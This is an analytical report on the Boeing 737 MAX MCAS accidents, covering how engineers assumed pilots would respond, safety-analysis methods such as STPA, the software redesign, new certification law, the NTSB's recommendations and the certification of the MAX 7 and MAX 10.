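- In an FAA study, more than 60 per cent of women, and between 15 and 65 per cent of men depending on age, could not exert the short-term force that US rules allow a design to demand.

These figures undermine the assumption that a trained crew will always respond correctly at once, but they do not give a failure rate for MCAS. In the NASA study, the emergencies that crews had not trained for may also have been harder in other ways. Boeing's figures come only from crashes, so they leave out every crew that responded well and survived.

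Endsley's testimony is weakest on the Ethiopian flight, for which she had only a preliminary report. She said the pilots in both accidents had no previous knowledge of MCAS, but also noted that the second flight took place after the FAA directive describing the failure.

She listed seven design principles that she believed could have prevented the crashes. They included comparing both sensors, letting pilots override MCAS with the control column, showing them when it was active and training them in its failures. Specialists knew most of these principles before Boeing designed MCAS. But applying them takes judgment, because they can conflict. For example, a new display for MCAS would have made it more visible but would also have competed with other alerts for the pilots' attention.

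Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a more systematic way to look for such problems, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is missing, given in the wrong circumstances, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, continued too long or stopped too soon. Finally, they ask why a controller might act that way.

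Applying these questions to MCAS quickly reveals the main danger. The computer could trim nose-down when it shouldn't because the only vane it used was reading too high. A pilot could stop trimming nose-up too soon because the control column felt lighter and the manual didn't explain that MCAS would start again from the new stabilizer position. Each time these two actions repeat, the stabilizer moves further nose-down. The analysis doesn't need failure probabilities, so a "major" rating would not have been a reason to end it early.

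Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, studied the crashes with a related method for a thesis that Leveson supervised. He found that Boeing had recorded its assumption that crews would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but not the underlying assumption that a false MCAS activation would always look continuous.

The runaway stabilizer checklist applied when uncommanded trim "occurs continuously", and it ended if the movement stopped after the crew disconnected the autopilot. But MCAS stopped and started, so a crew could reasonably have decided that the checklist did not apply or that the problem was over.

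Rose found that industry guidance called for engineers to list the assumptions they were unsure about but gave no systematic way to find assumptions they had not noticed. It was also poor at handling circular causes, in which a crew's response to one activation affects the next. Rose concluded in his thesis that STPA helped with both problems. However, he knew how the aircraft had crashed, so his success does not show that an analyst would have found the flaw in 2012. Boeing also did not strictly need a new method, because it had both the reset rule and the checklist's wording and could have compared them.

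An FAA-sponsored project provides better evidence that STPA can find flaws in advance. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that specialists from several regulators and NASA used STPA on systems that had already passed certification, without knowing what had gone wrong with them in service. The specialists found flaws that could make software shut down both engines in flight, and these matched real events in 2016 and 2018.

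The project also asked the specialists whether STPA would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (Van Houdt and Thomas, 2025) reports that 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent said no and 25 per cent did not answer, which would fit 11 in favour and one against on a panel of 16. This is much weaker evidence than the engine results, because the specialists already knew why the MAX had crashed. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. But the method was available in time, since industry had been using it for 10 to 20 years by 2024.

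Testing can also reveal unexpected conflicts between a person and a machine. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes tests of small drones that varied what the human operator did. The tests exposed a "tug-of-war" between operator and software, which the researchers compared to MCAS. A drone is much cheaper to test than an airliner, but Boeing already had a simulator in which pilots could have flown repeated MCAS activations.

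### The objection that pilots could always override MCAS

A defender of the original design can answer much of this theory by pointing out that pilots could override MCAS at any time. The captain of Lion Air 610 did so more than 20 times, and he had both the legal authority to do it and a working switch under his thumb.

The Airbus A330 strengthens the objection, because in normal operation its computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, whatever the pilot does with the controls. MCAS left pilots with more formal authority than that, yet airlines have flown Airbus aircraft safely for decades. The lack of an override therefore cannot be what made MCAS dangerous, and Endsley's rule that manual override should always be possible looks too broad.

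The objection is right that pilots had formal authority over MCAS, but they also needed to know when and why to use their controls. To override MCAS, a pilot had to notice the stabilizer moving, realise that it should not be moving, choose a control that would stop it and use that control for long enough. MAX pilots had to do this without help from the column cutout switches or the manual.

On Lion Air 610, the captain and the first officer had identical trim switches. The captain kept countering MCAS, but the first officer trimmed too little after he took over near the end of the flight. He had the same formal authority over MCAS as the captain but much less control in practice. He lacked what Billings, quoted by Woods and colleagues, called "effective authority".

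A lack of knowledge about what to do does not fully explain the Ethiopian crash, because the airline had received a warning and the crew used the cutout switches within a minute.

The reply is still partly right because Boeing's bulletin did not stress trimming the aircraft back before cutting power to the electric trim, and the airline passed the bulletin on in writing. Bainbridge had warned that people remember little of what they learn in theory without practice, and Endsley argued that pilots need experience of detecting and correcting a failure.

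Better knowledge of MCAS would not have solved everything. Once the electric trim was off, the crew knew they needed the manual trim wheel and tried it, but they physically could not turn it. A pilot has effective authority only if the control still works in the aircraft's current state.

The reply also does not explain why the crew left the engines near takeoff thrust, since pilots can reduce thrust without knowing about MCAS. No evidence could contradict a theory that blames each crash on some fact the crew did not know.

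A fairer test would compare simulator crews who received only the bulletin with crews who also learned to trim until the column felt light before cutting power to the trim motor. If both groups did equally badly, knowledge would matter less than the reply assumes. None of the trials described by KNKT, EAIB or the FAA made this comparison.

### Which automatic functions pilots need to know about

Even if knowledge matters, pilots cannot learn about every automatic function on an airliner. A discussion in the AI Incident Database gives the example of fuel injection in a car, which is fully automatic and which drivers hardly notice, even though its failure can be fatal. The severity of a failure alone therefore does not determine what an operator needs to know. If the engine stops, the driver has to steer to the side of the road whether or not they have heard of fuel injection.

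A workable rule is to tell pilots about a function if it meets both of these conditions:

1. A credible failure would require the crew to act within a limited time to keep the flight safe.
2. A crew who did not know about the function might misread the failure or respond wrongly.

The manual should then describe the signs of the failure, the action to take and anything that could make that action ineffective. It can leave out the engineering details.

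| Function | Would a failure need timely action? | Could ignorance mislead the operator? | Explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS from 2016 | Yes; two full activations could use up the remaining nose-down travel | Yes; it paused and could look like speed trim | Yes |
| MCAS as first designed | Yes, if it activated repeatedly | Yes, for the same reasons | Yes, though crews had more time |
| Yaw damper on a 737 | Rarely | Not much; a warning light identifies the fault | A short entry is enough |
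| Fuel injection in a car | Yes, if the engine stops | No; the loss of power is obvious | No |

A yaw damper automatically moves the rudder to keep the aircraft's nose from swinging from side to side. Losing it on a 737 usually makes the ride less comfortable but doesn't require a quick response. On some early jets that swung more strongly, a crew who lost the damper at high altitude might have had to slow down or descend promptly. The rule would then require a fuller explanation, because it depends on the effects of the failure, not the name of the function. The 737 gives pilots a switch and a warning light for the yaw damper. The original MAX had neither for MCAS, although an MCAS failure could require far more of the pilots.

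Boeing could accept the rule and still argue that MCAS did not meet the second condition, because the runaway checklist worked whatever the cause. The best answer is that, as Rose found, the checklist's wording did not match the way MCAS behaved.

The rule also shows why a warning may be useless without an explanation. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) points out that pilots gain nothing from knowing that the two vanes disagree unless they also know that the disagreement may affect MCAS.

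Manufacturers could apply the first condition with little new work, because the safety assessment already records where engineers relied on the crew. If engineers rate a failure as less severe because they expect pilots to correct it, they have already decided that it needs human action. Manual writers could check each of these cases in the assessment. This check would have flagged MCAS even in its 2012 form.

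The rule does not cover failures that nobody thought of, and an explanation does not help pilots who would have to act faster or pull harder than they can. In that case, Bainbridge's advice still applies, and the designer has to make the response automatic or remove the hazard.

### MCAS in writing about human oversight of AI

Several writers use MCAS as a warning about giving more authority to autonomous systems. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, describe the danger of "literal-minded" automation, which cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world itself. MCAS fits this description because it responded correctly to a high angle of attack that did not exist. Faulkner and Nicholson (2020), in *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy*, use the case to show that many small changes can produce a system that competes with people for control. *User Centered Design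 (VII)* (2021) draws the lesson that pilots in future cockpits that use AI need the final say, a fast way to interrupt the automation, coordinated alerts, and an accurate understanding of the system.

The comparison with systems that learn from data is weak because MCAS followed a short, fixed rule, and its engineers could have told pilots exactly what it would do with a false reading. A system that learns from data may follow no rule that its developers can write down, so they may be unable to explain it in the same way. It can also make mistakes when every sensor is working, and comparing two vanes would not catch those. The MAX is therefore good evidence that people struggle to oversee even a simple machine without being told how it works, but it offers little guidance on overseeing one that nobody can fully explain.

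## What the redesign and new rules changed in the reliance on pilots

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. By then Boeing had rewritten MCAS, and Congress was about to change how the FAA certifies airliners. Some changes since the crashes took work away from pilots. Others prepared pilots better for the work they still had, or only required manufacturers to state what they expected pilots to do. Taking work away is the most reliable protection, because it still helps when a crew is slow or confused.

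### How the new MCAS works

In its 2020 review, the FAA identified three safety issues in MCAS itself: it relied on one sensor, it could repeat its command, and it could move the stabilizer too far. Boeing changed all three:

1. The software compares both angle-of-attack vanes. If they disagree too much, it switches off the speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight.
2. MCAS can act only once for each high angle of attack that the vanes register. It no longer starts again five seconds after the pilot trims.
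3. MCAS cannot move the stabilizer to a position where the pilot could no longer control pitch with the column alone.

The third change helps most when a crew reacts slowly. The original software limited only the size of each stabilizer movement, but the new software limits where the stabilizer ends up. According to the FAA directive quoted in Aviation Today (2020), pilots will have enough control without using electric or manual trim.

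The flight control computers now also monitor each other, which guards against false trim commands caused by a fault in one computer. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* adds that the software compares the vane readings after the computers have processed them, so it catches processing errors as well as broken vanes.

Switching MCAS off is safe only because the aircraft flies acceptably without it. Leeham News describes the function as good to have but not necessary, which is fair as a description of how the aircraft flies, but Boeing had needed MCAS to meet the rules on column force. The FAA has in effect accepted that a MAX with a failed vane will finish its flight without MCAS. This seems a good compromise, since MCAS would help only if the aircraft also reached an unusually high angle of attack on the same flight.

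### The two accident failures under the new logic

The two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by up to 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302. Boeing says the new software keeps MCAS from activating if the vanes disagree by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. Both flights were far over that limit before the crews retracted the flaps, so with the new software MCAS would not have moved the stabilizer on either one.

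The crews would still have faced the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. KNKT's simulator run with the flaps extended suggests that crews could have managed these alerts, at least if they expected them. The Ethiopian crew might still have left the thrust too high and tried to engage the autopilot, but they would have had an aircraft in trim and more time to correct these mistakes.

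Even if the sensor comparison had also failed, the new software would have allowed only one activation on each flight, because the faulty vane never returned to a normal reading and the software would have treated its output as a single long period of high angle of attack. On Lion Air 610, the captain would have trimmed back once instead of more than 20 times, and he could have handed over an aircraft in balance. On Ethiopian 302, the captain's first press of the trim switch recovered only 0.2 units before MCAS started again. The new software would have prevented that second movement and stopped the first while the column could still hold the nose up.

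Comparing two vanes works best when they fail independently. One vane gives a false reading once in 20 million flight hours on the favourable estimate used earlier, so two independent failures in the same hour would occur about once in 400 trillion hours. Even at KNKT's rate of one failure per million hours, they would occur once in a trillion hours, a thousand times more rarely than the limit for a catastrophic failure.

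A shared cause could make both vanes wrong far more often than that. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*, reports that the FAA proposed a directive on the 737's vanes in August 2026, after frozen vanes turned out to have caused false stick-shaker warnings on another jet, the MD-90. If both vanes froze at similar angles, their readings would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. The other two limits on MCAS would still apply.

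The British Airline Pilots Association wanted a third angle-of-attack sensor, according to AirInsight's account of the 229 comments on the FAA's proposed directive. Although a third reading would do little more to restrain MCAS, it could help the crew a lot, because two readings can show that something is wrong but not which one is correct.

### New checklists and simulator training

The directive also changed what pilots read and practise. Every MAX now has a working AOA DISAGREE alert, and crews have revised checklists. Under the runaway stabilizer checklist, pilots must now relieve the column force with electric trim before they use the cutout switches. Boeing's November 2018 bulletin had left that step optional.

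Airlines must also train pilots on MCAS, including in a flight simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* describes the training as a way to help pilots respond to MCAS failures.

Training and checklists prepare pilots better but do not guarantee a correct response. In the December 2019 trials, airline crews made many procedural errors soon after extra training, though all of them recovered. Most of the safety gain therefore probably comes from the software, with training as a useful backup, especially for the false stall warnings and unreliable airspeed readings that the new MCAS does not prevent.

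### The duty to disclose

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to obtain "safety critical information" from anyone seeking a new or amended certificate for an airliner. FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, a policy notice signed in March 2026, sets out the law's five categories:

- systems that act on the flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew
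- the workings and failures of autopilots and automatic throttles
- any failure the applicant expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- handling that would break the rules without help from software
- the safety assessments for these systems

MCAS closely fits the first and fourth categories. Applicants must also report later changes that would "materially alter" what they submitted. The FAA interprets this to include anything that might undermine an assumption behind the certification, and it gives human factors and training as examples. It wants applicants to report a design change once it is more likely than not to happen.

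Under these terms, Boeing would have had to report the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees along with an updated safety assessment. The FAA also addressed the notice to its aircraft evaluation staff. Their predecessors did not know about the increase when they agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the manual. If the Act had been in force then, they would very likely have known.

It is less clear whether the law would have required Boeing to disclose the 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. The law covers failures that the applicant "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing kept its rating of "major". Boeing could have argued that one pilot's opinion was not the company's conclusion. The FAA could have answered that the result was new information affecting an assumption about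 pilots.

Boeing had written down its assumption that pilots would respond quickly, and the FAA had accepted it. Disclosing the assumption would not have shown whether it was right. A regulator needs some evidence of how crews behave to challenge such an assumption.

The duty also lacks detailed regulations. In March 2026, more than five years after the Act passed, the FAA was still working on a rule and relying on its notice, which has no legal force of its own. The FAA says applicants already submit this information under existing rules, though they may not label it safety critical.

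Congress also ordered an expert review of the assumptions about pilot response that the FAA and manufacturers rely on, and it changed who takes part when the FAA decides how much training an aircraft needs. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that these evaluations must now include airline pilots of varied experience from US and foreign carriers. This is an improvement on using only test pilots, but the evaluations determine training and come too late to be the main check on hazard ratings that engineers assigned years earlier.

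### What Congress asked for in exchange for an exemption

To reduce confusion from simultaneous alerts, the Act also required new airliners to have a crew alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots decide what to do first. The 737 has no such system. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 or the MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, by the Act's deadline of December 2022.

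Congress lifted the deadline that month. The requirement now covers only designs for which the manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, so it excludes the MAX. In exchange, Congress required two additions to every MAX. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes them as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. CAPA reported that Boeing would pay for the changes to existing aircraft.

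A computer can estimate the angle of attack from other flight data. This estimate, called a synthetic angle of attack, can serve as the third reading that the British pilots wanted, without a third vane. If it lets the aircraft reject a false reading before the stick shaker starts, the crew no longer has to work out which instruments to trust.

Pilots must still recognise a false warning themselves, but the shut-off lets them silence it. As a purpose-built control, it avoids the problems the FAA found in 2020 with pulling a circuit breaker. A pilot could still silence a genuine warning by mistake, so the two additions work best together.

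The best argument for the exchange is that pilots who fly several MAX models will have the same alerts in all of them. Without it, Boeing would have had to give the MAX 7 and MAX 10 a different alerting system from the one in the hundreds of aircraft already in service. The exchange also benefits those older aircraft, which the original requirement would not have changed. But it mainly addresses false angle-of-attack readings. When another fault sets off several alerts on a MAX, pilots will still have to work out their order of importance themselves.

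The deadlines for the additions run from the FAA's certification of the MAX 10 in October 2026. Newly built MAXs must have the additions from October 2027, and no MAX may fly without them from October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash. The FAA plans to check the work on US-registered aircraft, and other regulators will have to check it for airlines such as Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines.

### Rules and methods for testing assumptions

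The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022) proposed new standards for these assessments, and the agency adopted a final rule in August 2024. The rule sets common criteria for systems, including flight controls and engines, that engineers had assessed in different ways. The FAA also replaced Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A, the guidance that had let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly.

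Common criteria should make scattered documentation like that for MCAS easier to review. But a hazard rating still depends on what engineers expect the crew to do, which was the central problem in the MCAS case. An engineer who wrongly expects the crew to respond within three seconds can still reach the same wrong rating in a better-organised assessment.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has dealt with this problem more directly. FlightGlobal reports EASA's point that a severity rating may rely on crew action and is only right if that action has the expected effect. The MCAS assessment had treated pilots' recognition of a failure as almost automatic. EASA's guidance gives manufacturers a structured way to validate their assumptions about crews, including how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure, according to IFAirworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System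 Functional Hazard Assessments*.

Manufacturers have produced their own methods through a trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). GAMA (2023) reviewed the human factors recommendations that followed the crashes and identified 12 topics, including crew assumptions, response time and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) set out a way to predict what a qualified crew might do wrong or fail to do, both in normal flight and after a failure. An analyst applying this method to MCAS could have asked what would happen if the pilot trimmed back only part of the way.

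A prediction of this kind is limited by what the analyst can imagine, and someone still has to check it with pilots. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers how to choose these pilots. The industry now has much better tools than Boeing used in 2012, though the companies that will have to use them helped develop them.

### Progress on the NTSB's seven recommendations

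In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA, A-19-10 to A-19-16. Two of them depend on others because the FAA cannot require validated methods or diagnostic tools until somebody has developed them. The progress shown in the table is inferred from published measures and may not match the NTSB's formal classification of each recommendation as open or closed.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked for | Progress by late 2026 |
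|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Reassess the MAX with all alerts included, and change the design, procedures or training where needed | Largely met by the redesign, new training and crew trials |
| A-19-11 | Do the same for all other US airliner types | Limited; the disclosure duty covers new and amended certificates, not a review of every existing type |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 | EASA has issued guidance on the same problem |
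| A-19-13 | Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilot response | Partly met by EASA guidance and industry methods |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into FAA rules and guidance, and re-examine existing assumptions | Incomplete; the FAA has revised its safety assessment guidance, but its 2026 notice names no method for validating pilot response |
| A-19-15 | Set design standards for tools that help crews diagnose failures | Partly met by the Act's alerting requirement |
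| A-19-16 | Require such tools on airliners | Applies to designs submitted since 27 December 2020; the MAX has the two additions instead |

The FAA has made the most progress on the MAX itself and the least on the general method of safety assessment. Putting the MAX first was sensible in 2020, when it was about to carry passengers again. But the NTSB had warned in 2019 that manufacturers were still using the process behind the original MCAS assessment for other current and future designs. The call for validated methods was meant to fix that process, and seven years later it has been only partly met.

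### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. On the original MAX, it had delegated much of this work to Boeing. It also required changes to the flight control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system, and linked them to the Act and to NTSB recommendations.

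The MAX 10 followed on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it is the first airliner the FAA has certified under the Act's full requirements. The programme took nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. The aircraft has the enhanced angle-of-attack system, so crews flying this newest model will be the first to benefit from it.

The order of Boeing's work shows more about how well it tested its assumptions about pilots than the number of test flights does. In July, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that flight testing was complete and the system safety assessments were 32 per cent complete. The 32 per cent may count only finished documents, and much of the analysis may have been done earlier. Still, if an engineer finds a doubtful assumption about pilots after the last test flight, testing it will cause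 a delay that nobody on the programme wants.

### The fault during aborted landings

A software fault in the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along a programmed route, nearly delayed the MAX 10. In recent software versions, if a pilot changes the route after abandoning a landing, the autopilot can drop out of vertical navigation, the mode that follows the programmed climb, and switch to a simpler way of controlling pitch.

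The fault first appeared in service at WestJet, a Canadian airline, in November 2024. Boeing sent a bulletin to 737 operators in August 2026, the same month the FAA certified the MAX 7 with the affected software. After press reports in late September, the FAA said it would convene a review board.

Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) wrote in *Boeing faces potential 737 Max 10 delay as FAA reviews software issue* that the fault might add to pilots' workload during a missed landing. Boeing told them it had "reinforced existing pilot procedures" with operators while its engineers worked on a permanent fix.

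A panel of FAA safety experts met on Friday 2 October and decided the same day that the fault was not a safety concern. It reasoned that pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous" (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*). Boeing was to send airlines a bulletin on recognising and handling the fault, and the FAA was to alert US airlines and foreign regulators to it. The agency said it would consider further action if new information emerged.

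The first reason is strong and distinguishes this fault from MCAS. The software stops performing a function and leaves the pilot with simpler automation. It does not push the nose down, oppose the pilot's inputs or build up an error that the pilot must undo. A crew that reacts slowly may fly the wrong climb for a while, which could matter near high ground or other traffic, but they can correct the climb with ordinary controls.

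The second reason is a claim about what pilots will notice, as was Boeing's assumption that crews would readily recognise a false MCAS activation. In its statement, the FAA cites no trial in which airline crews met the fault without warning. Crews are also busy during an abandoned landing, changing thrust, flaps and landing gear and talking to controllers. The finding may well be right. The FAA had some experience to draw on from nearly two years of service since the first report, but it does not say in its brief explanation how often crews met the fault or how soon they noticed it.

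US airlines were more cautious and had avoided the new software for years because of this and other faults, keeping a version almost a decade old, according to Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 depend on the newer versions, so their operators can't keep the old one. Until Boeing corrects the software, pilots will still have the extra task that the bulletin prepares them for.

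### Whether the reforms are enough

FAA leaders have consistently said that the aircraft is safe. Steve Dickson, who headed the agency in 2020, expressed "100 percent confidence" in the redesigned MAX, according to Flying. Bryan Bedford, the administrator in 2026, called the review of the MAX 10 thorough. Boeing presents the enhanced angle-of-attack system as a further safety improvement. Leeham News, which neither makes nor certifies aircraft, concluded that small changes had turned MCAS from a hazardous function into one that would cause no trouble if triggered by mistake.

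In 2020, relatives of those who died and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review and what they saw as the agency's close ties with Boeing. The NTSB had a narrower objection, that manufacturers may rely on pilots responding in a particular way without good evidence that they will.

The FAA has the better case on MCAS itself, because the redesign works even if pilots respond slowly. A critic would have to find a failure that gets past the sensor comparison, the limit of one activation and the position limit together. Distrust of the FAA is a reason to check its analysis, but it is not evidence of such a failure.

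The NTSB's objection is much harder to answer for other systems. Boeing and the FAA knew what to examine on the MAX because two aircraft had crashed. On another design, engineers might rate a failure as major because they expect the crew to respond promptly. The FAA would now be more likely to see that assumption, but it still has no general requirement to test it first on ordinary airline pilots who do not know what is about to fail.
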